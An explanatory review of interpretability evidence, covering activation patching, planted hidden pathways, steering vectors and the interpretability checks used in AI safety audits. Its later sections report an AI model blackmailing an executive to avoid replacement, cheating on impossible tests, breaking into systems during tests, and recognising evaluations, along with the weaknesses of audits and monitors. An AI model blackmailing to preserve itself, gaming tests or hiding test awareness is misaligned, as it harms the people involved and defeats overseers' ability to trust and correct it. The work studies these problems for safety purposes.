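Grant and colleagues call divergence *harmless* if it makes no difference to the computation that the claim is about. The simplest case is a change that doesn't affect the next layer's output. Suppose the next layer receives two numbers, x and y, and computes x − y and 2x − 2y, so it turns (3, 1) into (2, 4). If an intervention adds 10 to both numbers, the layer receives (13, 11) and still computes (2, 4), even if no input produces (13, 11). Divergence can also be harmless if a later layer responds only to whether a number is positive, and the intervention changes the number's size but not its sign.

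Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after the intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with four input numbers (a, b, c, d) and three hidden units:

- Unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to the activations of class B.

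| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "A". But the patch with a total of 0.5 works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural activation. The other patch works through unit 1, which is active in one of the natural class A activations.

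Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point between natural activations of the intended class. In this example, the move makes the change of answer disappear, which they take as confirmation that the change came from a hidden pathway. However, both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is zero, so the check also removes the change that worked through unit 1. That point is the average of the two class A activations, yet the network doesn't classify it as "A". So if an effect disappears under this check, that isn't enough to show that it came from a hidden pathway.

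An intervention can also change behaviour in contexts that the experimenter hasn't tested. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", which depends partly on a number supplied by the context. When the number is 0, the patch through unit 3 produces "A" as intended. When it is 0.9, the same patch produces "C", which none of the four natural activations would produce in that context. An experimenter who tested only the first context would miss this *dormant behavioural change*, and nobody can test every context.

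The same divergence can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* computational pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. The patch through unit 3 is good evidence that adding the vector can make the network answer "A", but not that the network normally recognises class A that way. The first claim may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network. In the example with x − y, adding 10 to both numbers is harmless for a claim about the layer's output, but it would distort a claim about how much x alone contributes, because x's contribution rises by 10 even though the change in y cancels this in the output.

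### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence with an auxiliary loss for DAS. For each swap, they find natural activations from inputs that have the variable values the swap is meant to produce. If a swap should combine a plural subject with a singular last noun, for example, the target h* is the average activation for real phrases of that kind. They then penalise the distance between the patched activation ĥ and this target, and reward pointing in the same direction:

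L = ½|ĥ − h*|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

They first added this loss to DAS in a language model that judges prices. Small weights on the loss reduced divergence while preserving interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The original dataset contained few suitable inputs, so they had to generate more to obtain the targets.

A modified loss penalises divergence only within the subspaces that DAS identifies as causal. Grant and colleagues tested it on a small network that sorts simulated activations into ten classes using two correlated features. Ordinary DAS had an earth mover's distance of 0.032 and an IIA of 99.7%, while training with only the new loss gave 0.007 and 99.9%. The new loss also did better when they trained on closely spaced classes and tested on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 trained maps, divergence explained 73% of the variation in IIA on new classes. This doesn't show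 that lower divergence caused the better transfer, because the maps were trained with three different objectives, which could have affected both. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces harmless divergence as well as pernicious divergence.

Another approach is to move activations along the curved surface on which natural ones lie. On the circle, a straight path from (r, 0) to (0, r) cuts through the inside, while every point along the arc is natural. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits such a surface and intervenes along it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a model's predictions stayed much closer to the intended distribution along a curved path than along a straight one. These methods assume that an activation close to natural ones leads to natural computation in later layers.

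### Planting hidden pathways in language models

To test that assumption, researchers need to know which interventions work through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by adding their own pathways to four language models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

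Each planted unit computes max(0, u·x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP at the last token and u is a direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of them, and the model behaves as before. If an intervention raises u·x above b, the unit switches on and can change the answer.

In three of the four designs tested, at least one neuron behaves unusually. The pathway in these designs uses new units, drives one existing neuron, or drives 64 existing neurons. The fourth design, *in-range*, spreads its effect over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of their values is unnatural.

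Liu and Chen could switch the planted pathways off, so they knew which results depended on them. A *wrong-mechanism success* is an intervention that produces the source's answer only when the pathways are on. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including some with no planted pathway for comparison.

### Why distance fails as a warning sign

The table shows how well three methods identified wrong-mechanism successes. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

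| Planted pathway | Distance from nearby natural activations | Clamping | Clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in single neurons (three designs) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, distance scored below 0.5 for every model and design, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let a small, ordinary-looking change flip the decision, while genuine successes often needed a larger one. Distance also doesn't measure whether later layers respond to a change. In a small synthetic network, distance thresholds that caught 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged at least 93% of the harmless changes that later layers ignored.

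Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, was inconsistent (0.28 to 0.82). A procedure from Grant and colleagues, which adds the unnatural part of an activation to natural activations and checks whether the output changes, was also inconsistent (0.23 to 0.87).

These results count against some checks researchers currently use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched activations by Mahalanobis distance. It labels a flagged activation pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect, and harmless otherwise. But a large effect could come from the model's own mechanism, and a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism might never be flagged if its activations are close to natural ones.

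*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defends its interventions on Gemma 3 by showing that the altered activations had a cosine above 0.99 with the originals and similar lengths. But activations from different trials already had cosines mostly above 0.997 with each other, so we can learn little from this measure about what an intervention changed. The paper also argues that the interventions moved activations about equally far at several positions but affected the output at only one. That is good evidence against general disruption, but a hidden pathway could also respond to just one position.

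### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen's own method looks at later layers:

1. Run natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer.
3. Repeat it, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer, one layer at a time.
4. Divide the loss in the answer's margin by the typical margin on natural prompts.

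If a change in the answer depends on neurons being outside their natural ranges, clamping them to those ranges should reverse it. In the network with four inputs, clamping unit 3 to zero reverses the change through the hidden pathway. The change through unit 1 survives because 0.25 is a natural value for that unit. Clamping can therefore distinguish the two cases, which Grant and colleagues' projection could not do.

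The clamping method's high scores on the three visible designs are less impressive than they look, because clamping a new unit to its natural value of zero is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen treat these designs as a sanity check. The in-range design is a harder test because clamping each neuron separately leaves unnatural combinations intact. For example, if two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but are never naturally both at 1, clamping would still allow both to be at 1. On this design, the method scored 0.94 for agreement in GPT-2 but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

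Moving each later layer's activation towards similar natural ones before clamping raised the in-range scores to 0.73–0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen. For pronouns, the scores were still only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

### How often DAS used the planted pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. The table shows the percentage of DAS's successes in which those pathways supplied more than half of the answer's margin.

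| Model | Pronouns, visible designs | Pronouns, in-range | Agreement, visible designs | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95 | 17 | 0.2–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 | 38 |

DAS often used a hidden pathway instead of the model's own mechanism when the pathway was easier to use. This happened even without training on the altered model. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the original models and then applied it at 0.2 to 4 times its normal strength with visible pathways present, those pathways still dominated 31–77% of successes on the pronoun task.

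They also prevented DAS from using either the direction it had found in the original model or the 32 directions along which activations varied most. With visible pathways present, DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples, and 76–100% of those successes came mainly from the planted pathways. On agreement in the Pythia models, only 20–51% of successes came mainly from the planted pathways, probably because the models' own signal extended beyond the excluded directions. Success in a restricted subspace therefore doesn't by itself reveal a hidden pathway.

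Penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2. With unrestricted DAS on pronouns, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The model's own mechanism was evidently available to DAS even without the penalty. With restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of the remaining ones still relied mainly on visible pathways.

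These percentages are weak evidence of how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen made the planted pathways strong and designed half of the units to push towards the expected answer where possible.

### The same test on unmodified models

Liu and Chen therefore applied clamping to the original models, and counted a success as suspect if clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in any model or task, including the indirect-object task. This is reassuring for standard methods, but only about problems the test can detect.

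Restricted DAS also passed in most models. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction. DAS then succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspect. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a model's genuine signal can be spread across many directions.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four main directions excluded, about 30% of restricted DAS successes on agreement (49 of 154 and 47 of 155) and 12–14% on pronouns were suspect. All occurred at the last token in layer 20, where whole-state patching produced no suspect successes and ordinary DAS produced two in 808. The neurons involved were active on natural inputs but went outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because the model had no planted pathway that could be switched off to confirm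 the mechanism. Clamping could also exaggerate the dependence if it disturbs later layers.

In a positive control, the same threshold was applied to models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the pathway relied on single neurons outside their natural ranges, but at most 2.6% when it relied on unnatural combinations of in-range values. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against reliance on single out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence against reliance on unnatural combinations.

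The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models it clamps them in only about every second later layer. It doesn't cover pathways through attention or at other positions. This is a serious gap for DAS, because Tanyel and Ayvaz traced much of the method's excess effect to changes in attention.

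## Does steering show that the model uses the direction?

Steering a model means adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs to change what it does. Unlike in activation patching, the researcher chooses both the size and the direction of the change.

### Building and adding a vector

Most steering vectors are differences between averages. To steer grammatical number, a researcher would:

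1. Run the model on many phrases with plural subjects and many with singular ones, and record the activations at one layer and token position.
2. Subtract the singular average from the plural average to get a vector d.
3. Run the model on new phrases, but replace each activation h at that layer with h + αd, where α sets the strength.
4. Count how often the verb changes.

With α = 1, this moves the average singular activation to the plural average. With α = 10, it overshoots the plural average by nine times the distance between the two averages.

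*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers often compute a candidate vector at many layers and positions, then keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect. Because they select the vector for its effect, that effect is weaker evidence about the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists refusal, personality and factuality among the targets of activation steering, and says it is unclear precisely why the method works.

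The vector can also be one of the features of a sparse autoencoder, which writes each activation as a sum:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ, fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant vector. Training encourages accurate sums that use few features, so most of the fᵢ are zero. Researchers usually give a feature a name, such as "green", based on the texts that activate it most. They steer by adding a multiple of dᵢ or by changing fᵢ. The name describes when the feature is active, which may differ from what the feature does.

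### Control without use

Suppose the later layers compute the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as w·h, where h is the activation. Adding αd to h changes this difference by α(w·d), so any vector d that isn't at right angles to w will flip the verb if α is large enough and has the right sign. How much the direction matters on ordinary inputs depends on how widely their activations spread along it. If d has length one, w·d is 0.5, and ordinary activations lie between −0.1 and 0.1 along d, then the direction accounts for at most 0.1 logits of the difference between any two phrases, while steering with α = 20 adds 10 logits.

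Shih and colleagues found something similar in real models. They gave a model ten examples of a task, such as translating "dog" into "perro", but shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the words. To get the model to do the task anyway, they added a *function vector*, made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on correct examples. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English into Spanish. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of copying the last token's activations from the prompt with correct answers, at the chosen layer and every later one.

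| Change at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The vector worked only at its usual size, which was far larger than the natural change in both models. The models' own activations had almost no effect at the same location. The vector's success is therefore not evidence that the models represent the task there, though they may represent it at earlier tokens or build it up over several layers.

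Part of the effect also depended on particular words. When Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not reverse.

In one experiment from the same paper, the model does use what the researchers edited. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depended on the order of the moves. They changed the activation at the current state's token to encode the opposite value for this part, leaving the visible text the same. The change was no larger than the average difference between the two states. In two versions of the task, the model then applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces. When they switched the next move, the prediction changed accordingly,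 whereas a vector that simply promoted one answer would have promoted it whatever the next move was.

A function vector for the first version of this task produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples. It made a different change from the successful edit, with at most 13.4% of its squared length in the subspace where that edit took place, although later layers might have converted it into that form. Judged by behaviour alone, it would look like a slightly weaker form of the same edit.

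### Controls and what they rule out

Adding other vectors of equal size tests whether any vector that large would have the same effect. The Llama vector passed this test, since four comparison vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, a random vector had an effect of 0.175, well below the function vector's 0.544, but three non-random vectors had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. Two of these came from the same task, so we would expect them to work, but the third was a function vector for a different task. A researcher who compared the Qwen vector only with a random one would have wrongly concluded that it was specific to the past tense.

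Measuring the effect of steering at several strengths helps if some of them lie within the natural range. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters. They then steered the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3.1 along a probe's direction, at 1 to 32 times the standard deviation of ordinary activations along it. At strengths of 16 and 32, steering one way raised the share of such events and steering the other way lowered it, as intended. In any distribution, at most one value in 256 lies 16 or more standard deviations from the average. The result therefore shows that the direction can control the story, but gives little evidence about whether its ordinary variation does. With only 100 stories per condition, the experiment could also have missed a small effect at lower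 strengths.

Researchers should also check that the steered model otherwise works normally. If steering makes it incoherent, a change in one behaviour may just be a side effect. The check needs to be demanding, because a model can keep answering "True" or "False" in the right format when it can no longer process the question.

Removing the direction tests whether the model needs it, which adding more of it can't show. Negative steering differs from removal because it pushes the activation past neutral to the opposite side. Removal may have little effect even when the model normally uses the direction, because other components may make up for the loss.

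Finally, researchers can check whether the model's position along the direction predicts its behaviour when nobody intervenes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) rightly argues that reading a variable from a direction and also steering with it is a stricter test than either alone, but a direction can pass both without being used. For example, the sum of the first two units in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network predicts the output perfectly, and moving along it changes the output by the right amount. It also passes a removal test, because removing it turns the hidden values (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x) and makes the output zero. The usual steering controls would therefore miss the problem, but a comparison with whole-state patching reveals it.

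### Which features carry a direction's effect?

*Decodability is Not Causality* studied a truth probe that separates true from false statements almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). The probe relied on a mixture of features, only some of which affected the model's answers. To measure how much of the whole direction's effect different features carry, the paper used prompts that told the model to answer incorrectly. It first removed the probe's whole direction from layer 20, then removed sets of 16 sparse autoencoder features chosen in different ways.

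| What the experiment removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features that rank highly for both alignment with the probe and influence on the output | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The direction has a causal effect, but the features most closely aligned with it account for only about a third of that effect. The size of the removal doesn't explain this, because these features made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the set that flipped 12.1% of answers.

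Alignment is a poor guide to how much a feature contributes to a probe's score because it ignores how active the feature is. A feature with activity fᵢ and direction dᵢ adds fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score of a probe with weights w. A feature with w·dᵢ = 0.9 adds only 0.09 if its activity is 0.1, while one with w·dᵢ = 0.3 adds 1.5 if its activity is 5. Naming a direction after the features most aligned with it can therefore misdescribe what contributes most to the score.

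The flips also went mostly one way. In one set of 800 statements, removing 16 features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model became no more accurate, so the experiment shows that the features affected which word it chose, but not that they affected its honesty. Removing the whole direction left more than four in five answers unchanged, so most answers didn't depend on it at that layer. These results come from one model and one main task.

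*Circuits Updates* (2026), which reports preliminary results from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, looks at what a feature connects to. The team used features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but models what the MLPs compute. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", two active features both seem to mean "green", since they respond to similar texts and promote similar words. But suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

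Their connections to later features explain the difference. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one that produces the word "green", while the second connects to features for writing colour codes. This suggested testing the second feature with a question about the hex code for green, and suppressing the feature did change the model's answer.

The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt, and the team asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature most. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, and adding its later connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355.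 Ten groups is a small sample, and the best score is still much closer to chance than to perfect. But the approach is useful, as the green example shows, because the connections were weighted by how often features are active together on ordinary inputs. They therefore offer evidence about normal computation that steering alone doesn't provide.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these kinds of evidence. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionless dialogues.

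The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers as the painkiller dose in a message rose from safe to dangerous. This is good evidence that the model encodes emotion concepts.

#### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to compute an Elo score for each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction more tended to score lower (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering on scores closely tracked the correlation between activation and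 score measured without steering (r = 0.85).

This agreement makes it unlikely that the vectors were just disrupting the model, since disruption would not raise and lower preferences in the predicted pattern. But it is weaker evidence than 35 independent confirmations would be. An emotion's correlation with preference depended largely on how positive the emotion was (r = 0.76), so much of the agreement could come from a single direction between pleasant and unpleasant.

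The steering may also have been too strong. At several layers, the researchers added steering vectors half as long as a typical activation. The reported positions of the 64 activities along "blissful" range only from −0.019 to 0.038. If these positions are also fractions of the activation's length, the steering vector was about nine times as large as the whole range. At this strength, the model described defrauding elderly people as if the task were to brighten someone's day, so some of the change in preferences may come from the model misreading the activity.

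Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the natural correlation with preference was similar across layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that later components read the emotion from the middle layers.

#### Blackmail and cheating on tests

In another experiment, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of unsteered runs. The steering vectors were only 5% as long as a typical activation.

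| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 72% | 0% |
| "Calm" | 0% | 66% |

In seven programming tasks with impossible tests, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength along the "desperate" direction increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Steering along the "calm" direction had the opposite effect.

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Vectors for *hidden* emotions, built from dialogues in which a speaker conceals what they feel, had little or no effect. The main text reports no comparison with random vectors, but vectors for related concepts are arguably a harder test, as the Qwen result suggests.

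A single behavioural score could still have misled the researchers. Adding more of the "angry" direction raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of 0.025 and then lowered it. At high strengths, the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat, so the lower rate did not mean better behaviour.

#### What the evidence supports

The study provides strong evidence for encoding and control, but only suggestive evidence for use. Across six versions of the scenario, "desperate" was more active on the prompts that led to more blackmail, but a more threatening prompt could cause both. Subtracting the vector eliminated blackmail in one scenario. This is consistent with ordinary runs depending on the vector, but the subtraction might also have made the model unnaturally calm. It is hard to tell because the paper reports natural activity in standard deviations but steering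 strength as a fraction of activation length. A more direct test would be to hold activity along "desperate" at its level in runs without blackmail and check whether the blackmail rate falls.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions", which they define as behaviour *mediated* by representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they acknowledge that many other factors probably contribute to blackmail. Mediation is the strongest of the four claims, and these experiments don't establish it. The experiments would need to show that a threatening situation leads to blackmail through this representation and not mainly by another route.

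The name of the vector is also open to question. Anthropic later tested several features related to desperation in the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one feature made the model blackmail, and that feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. An average over desperate stories could easily combine both kinds of feature. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) also questions the conclusion, asking whether these states do for the model what emotions do for living things, a question that changing the blackmail rate doesn't answer.

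### Other models and simple baselines

Steering doesn't carry over reliably from one model to another, even when both encode the property. Of the four models that Jung and colleagues studied, Gemma-4-31B gave the best predictions of upcoming events. But in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering failed to control Gemma's stories, although the same method worked in OLMo. Their probes predicted the very next event better than predictors that used only the text so far, but had no clear advantage for later events.

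Sparse autoencoder features also have a mixed record. *Decodability is Not Causality* cites evaluations in which these features gave weaker control than features learned from labelled data and did not consistently outperform ordinary probes.

The simplest alternative to steering is prompting. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) compared the two in three models that generate videos of a rolling ball, using only videos in which the ball would otherwise roll left. Adding a probe's "right" direction reversed the ball more often than prompting for rightward motion did. Adding the "left" direction controlled for general disruption, but it could not show whether an unrelated vector would also send the ball right.

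Outperforming the prompt with a steering vector is useful for controlling the video. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally determines a direction, because a steering vector, unlike a prompt, can bypass the model's ordinary processing. The prompt may have done worse because the models follow instructions poorly, or the vector may have pushed them further than any input would.

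## What interpretability evidence have safety audits relied on?

A safety audit investigates whether an AI system might cause serious harm, usually to inform a decision about releasing or restricting it. An audit relies on interpretability if one of its conclusions would be weaker without evidence from the model's activations. Such conclusions make three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Example | What would support it |
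|---|---|---|
| **Prediction:** an internal signal predicts bad behaviour | When this probe's score is high, the answer is probably deceptive | Low error rates on the kind of data the audit covers |
| **Cause:** an internal state produces a behaviour | The model behaved well because it recognised a test | Changing only that state changes the behaviour |
| **Absence:** the model lacks a bad disposition | The model has no hidden goal that would lead it to sabotage its developer's work | A search that would probably have found such a goal did not find one |

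A prediction requires only that the activations encode something that goes along with the behaviour. A causal claim requires the model to use it.

### Why absence is the hardest to support

One clear example can show that a model has a bad disposition, but not that it lacks one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment" but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

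How much a failed search tells us depends on its sensitivity s, the probability that it would find the disposition if the model had it. If p is the probability of the disposition before the search, and the search never raises a false alarm, then the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose p is 10%. A search that finds nothing lowers this to 1.1% if its sensitivity is 90%, but only to 8.2% if its sensitivity is 20%. For a hidden disposition in a real model, s is usually unknown, and the search may use the wrong layer, direction or prompts. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) add in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a sparse autoencoder feature can fail to activate on some examples of the concept it seems to represent. An inactive "deception" feature is therefore weak evidence of honesty until somebody has measured how often it misses known deception.

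Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the company's models, and gives four arguments. Such misalignment is unlikely given Anthropic's experience with earlier models, and somewhat unlikely given its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. The training processes Anthropic actually used are also somewhat unlikely to have produced it, and the alignment assessment of the models makes its presence unlikely.

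Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular problem, and that each of two searches would detect the problem half the time if it existed. If the searches' errors are independent, two clean results lower the probability to 2.7%. If both searches miss the same cases, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 5.3%. Anthropic's confidence in earlier models presumably rests partly on assessments like the current one, so the two arguments could miss the same problems. One possible reason is a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its report, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

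Developers can check the sensitivity of a transcript search by seeing whether it finds incidents they already know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

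Finding the four known incidents is a small positive control. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. All four also happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident. A disposition that has not yet affected behaviour may also leave none of the visible traces, such as web addresses, that a break-in leaves.

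### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure an audit's sensitivity by planting something for the auditors to find. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, teams examined a model trained to have a hidden objective. Lan and colleagues cite this work as an example of how interpretability can contribute to auditing.

The organisers of such an exercise know the right answer, so they can tell a correct finding from one that is merely plausible, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model. A success is evidence that those searchers, with those tools, can find that objective. It is much weaker evidence that they could find an objective that arose unintentionally, which might have a different form or affect fewer situations.

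A successful audit also doesn't show what interpretability contributed. Auditors may find the objective by talking to the model or reading its training data, and then find a matching feature because they know what to look for. Measuring interpretability's contribution requires comparing similar teams that have the same access to everything except the model's activations, which only some of them can see.

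Interpretability could plausibly help with this kind of search. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that his team tried sparse autoencoders on a range of practical tasks and found that they worked well for suggesting explanations nobody had expected. Linear probes and steering vectors did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. A team looking for a hidden objective starts without a specific concept to test for, but has one once it suspects a particular objective.

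### Steering against test awareness

Behavioural tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. Anthropic measured a 0% rate of misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Nanda, but the model was also much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. To find out how it would behave without recognising them, Anthropic's interpretability team built a steering vector from the difference between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it during the misalignment tests.

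Nanda says this seemed to stop Sonnet from treating the tests as tests, so Anthropic could use them again. Google DeepMind's team made this example the motivating one in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda contrasts the example's simplicity with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, which did not help here.

The most that such an experiment can establish directly is how the model behaves when someone subtracts the vector. What follows about the unsteered model depends on the result:

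| Result after steering | Explanation the audit is testing | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rises | Recognising the test had made the model behave better | The vector also carries something else, such as caution, or the steering impairs the model's judgement |
| Misbehaviour stays at zero | The model behaves well whether or not it recognises a test | The model still recognises the test through information the vector doesn't cover |

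The two example prompts differ in whether there is a test, but also in whether they mention a real user who could be harmed by a bad answer. Subtracting the difference might therefore change how much the model considers a user's interests. The comparisons with other vectors of the same size, discussed in the previous section, help with the alternatives in the top row but not with those in the bottom row, which covers the result a developer would most like to see. If the model stops mentioning tests, it may no longer recognise them, or it may still recognise them without saying so.

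For this reason, auditors have begun to look for test awareness that the model doesn't express. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview for unspoken awareness and then tried to suppress it. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) The search relies on a prediction that certain activations indicate awareness, and the suppression is a causal test of what that awareness does. Together they are stronger evidence than either alone, provided that the suppression removes what the search detected.

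### Test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports how often its models recognise tests internally. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the readouts from the model's activations show no sign of test awareness. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak, or that the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect it to a concrete choice. These are the shares of transcripts that scored at least 6, as given by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

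| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic defines a high score causally: the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". But a judge reading a transcript and a set of readouts sees only that the awareness and the choice occur together. In some transcripts, the model might have made the same choice without that awareness. The scores better support the prediction that Mythos 5.2 will show internal signs of recognising a test in a large minority of audit transcripts. Even comparing scores between models assumes that the tools detect awareness equally well in each model.

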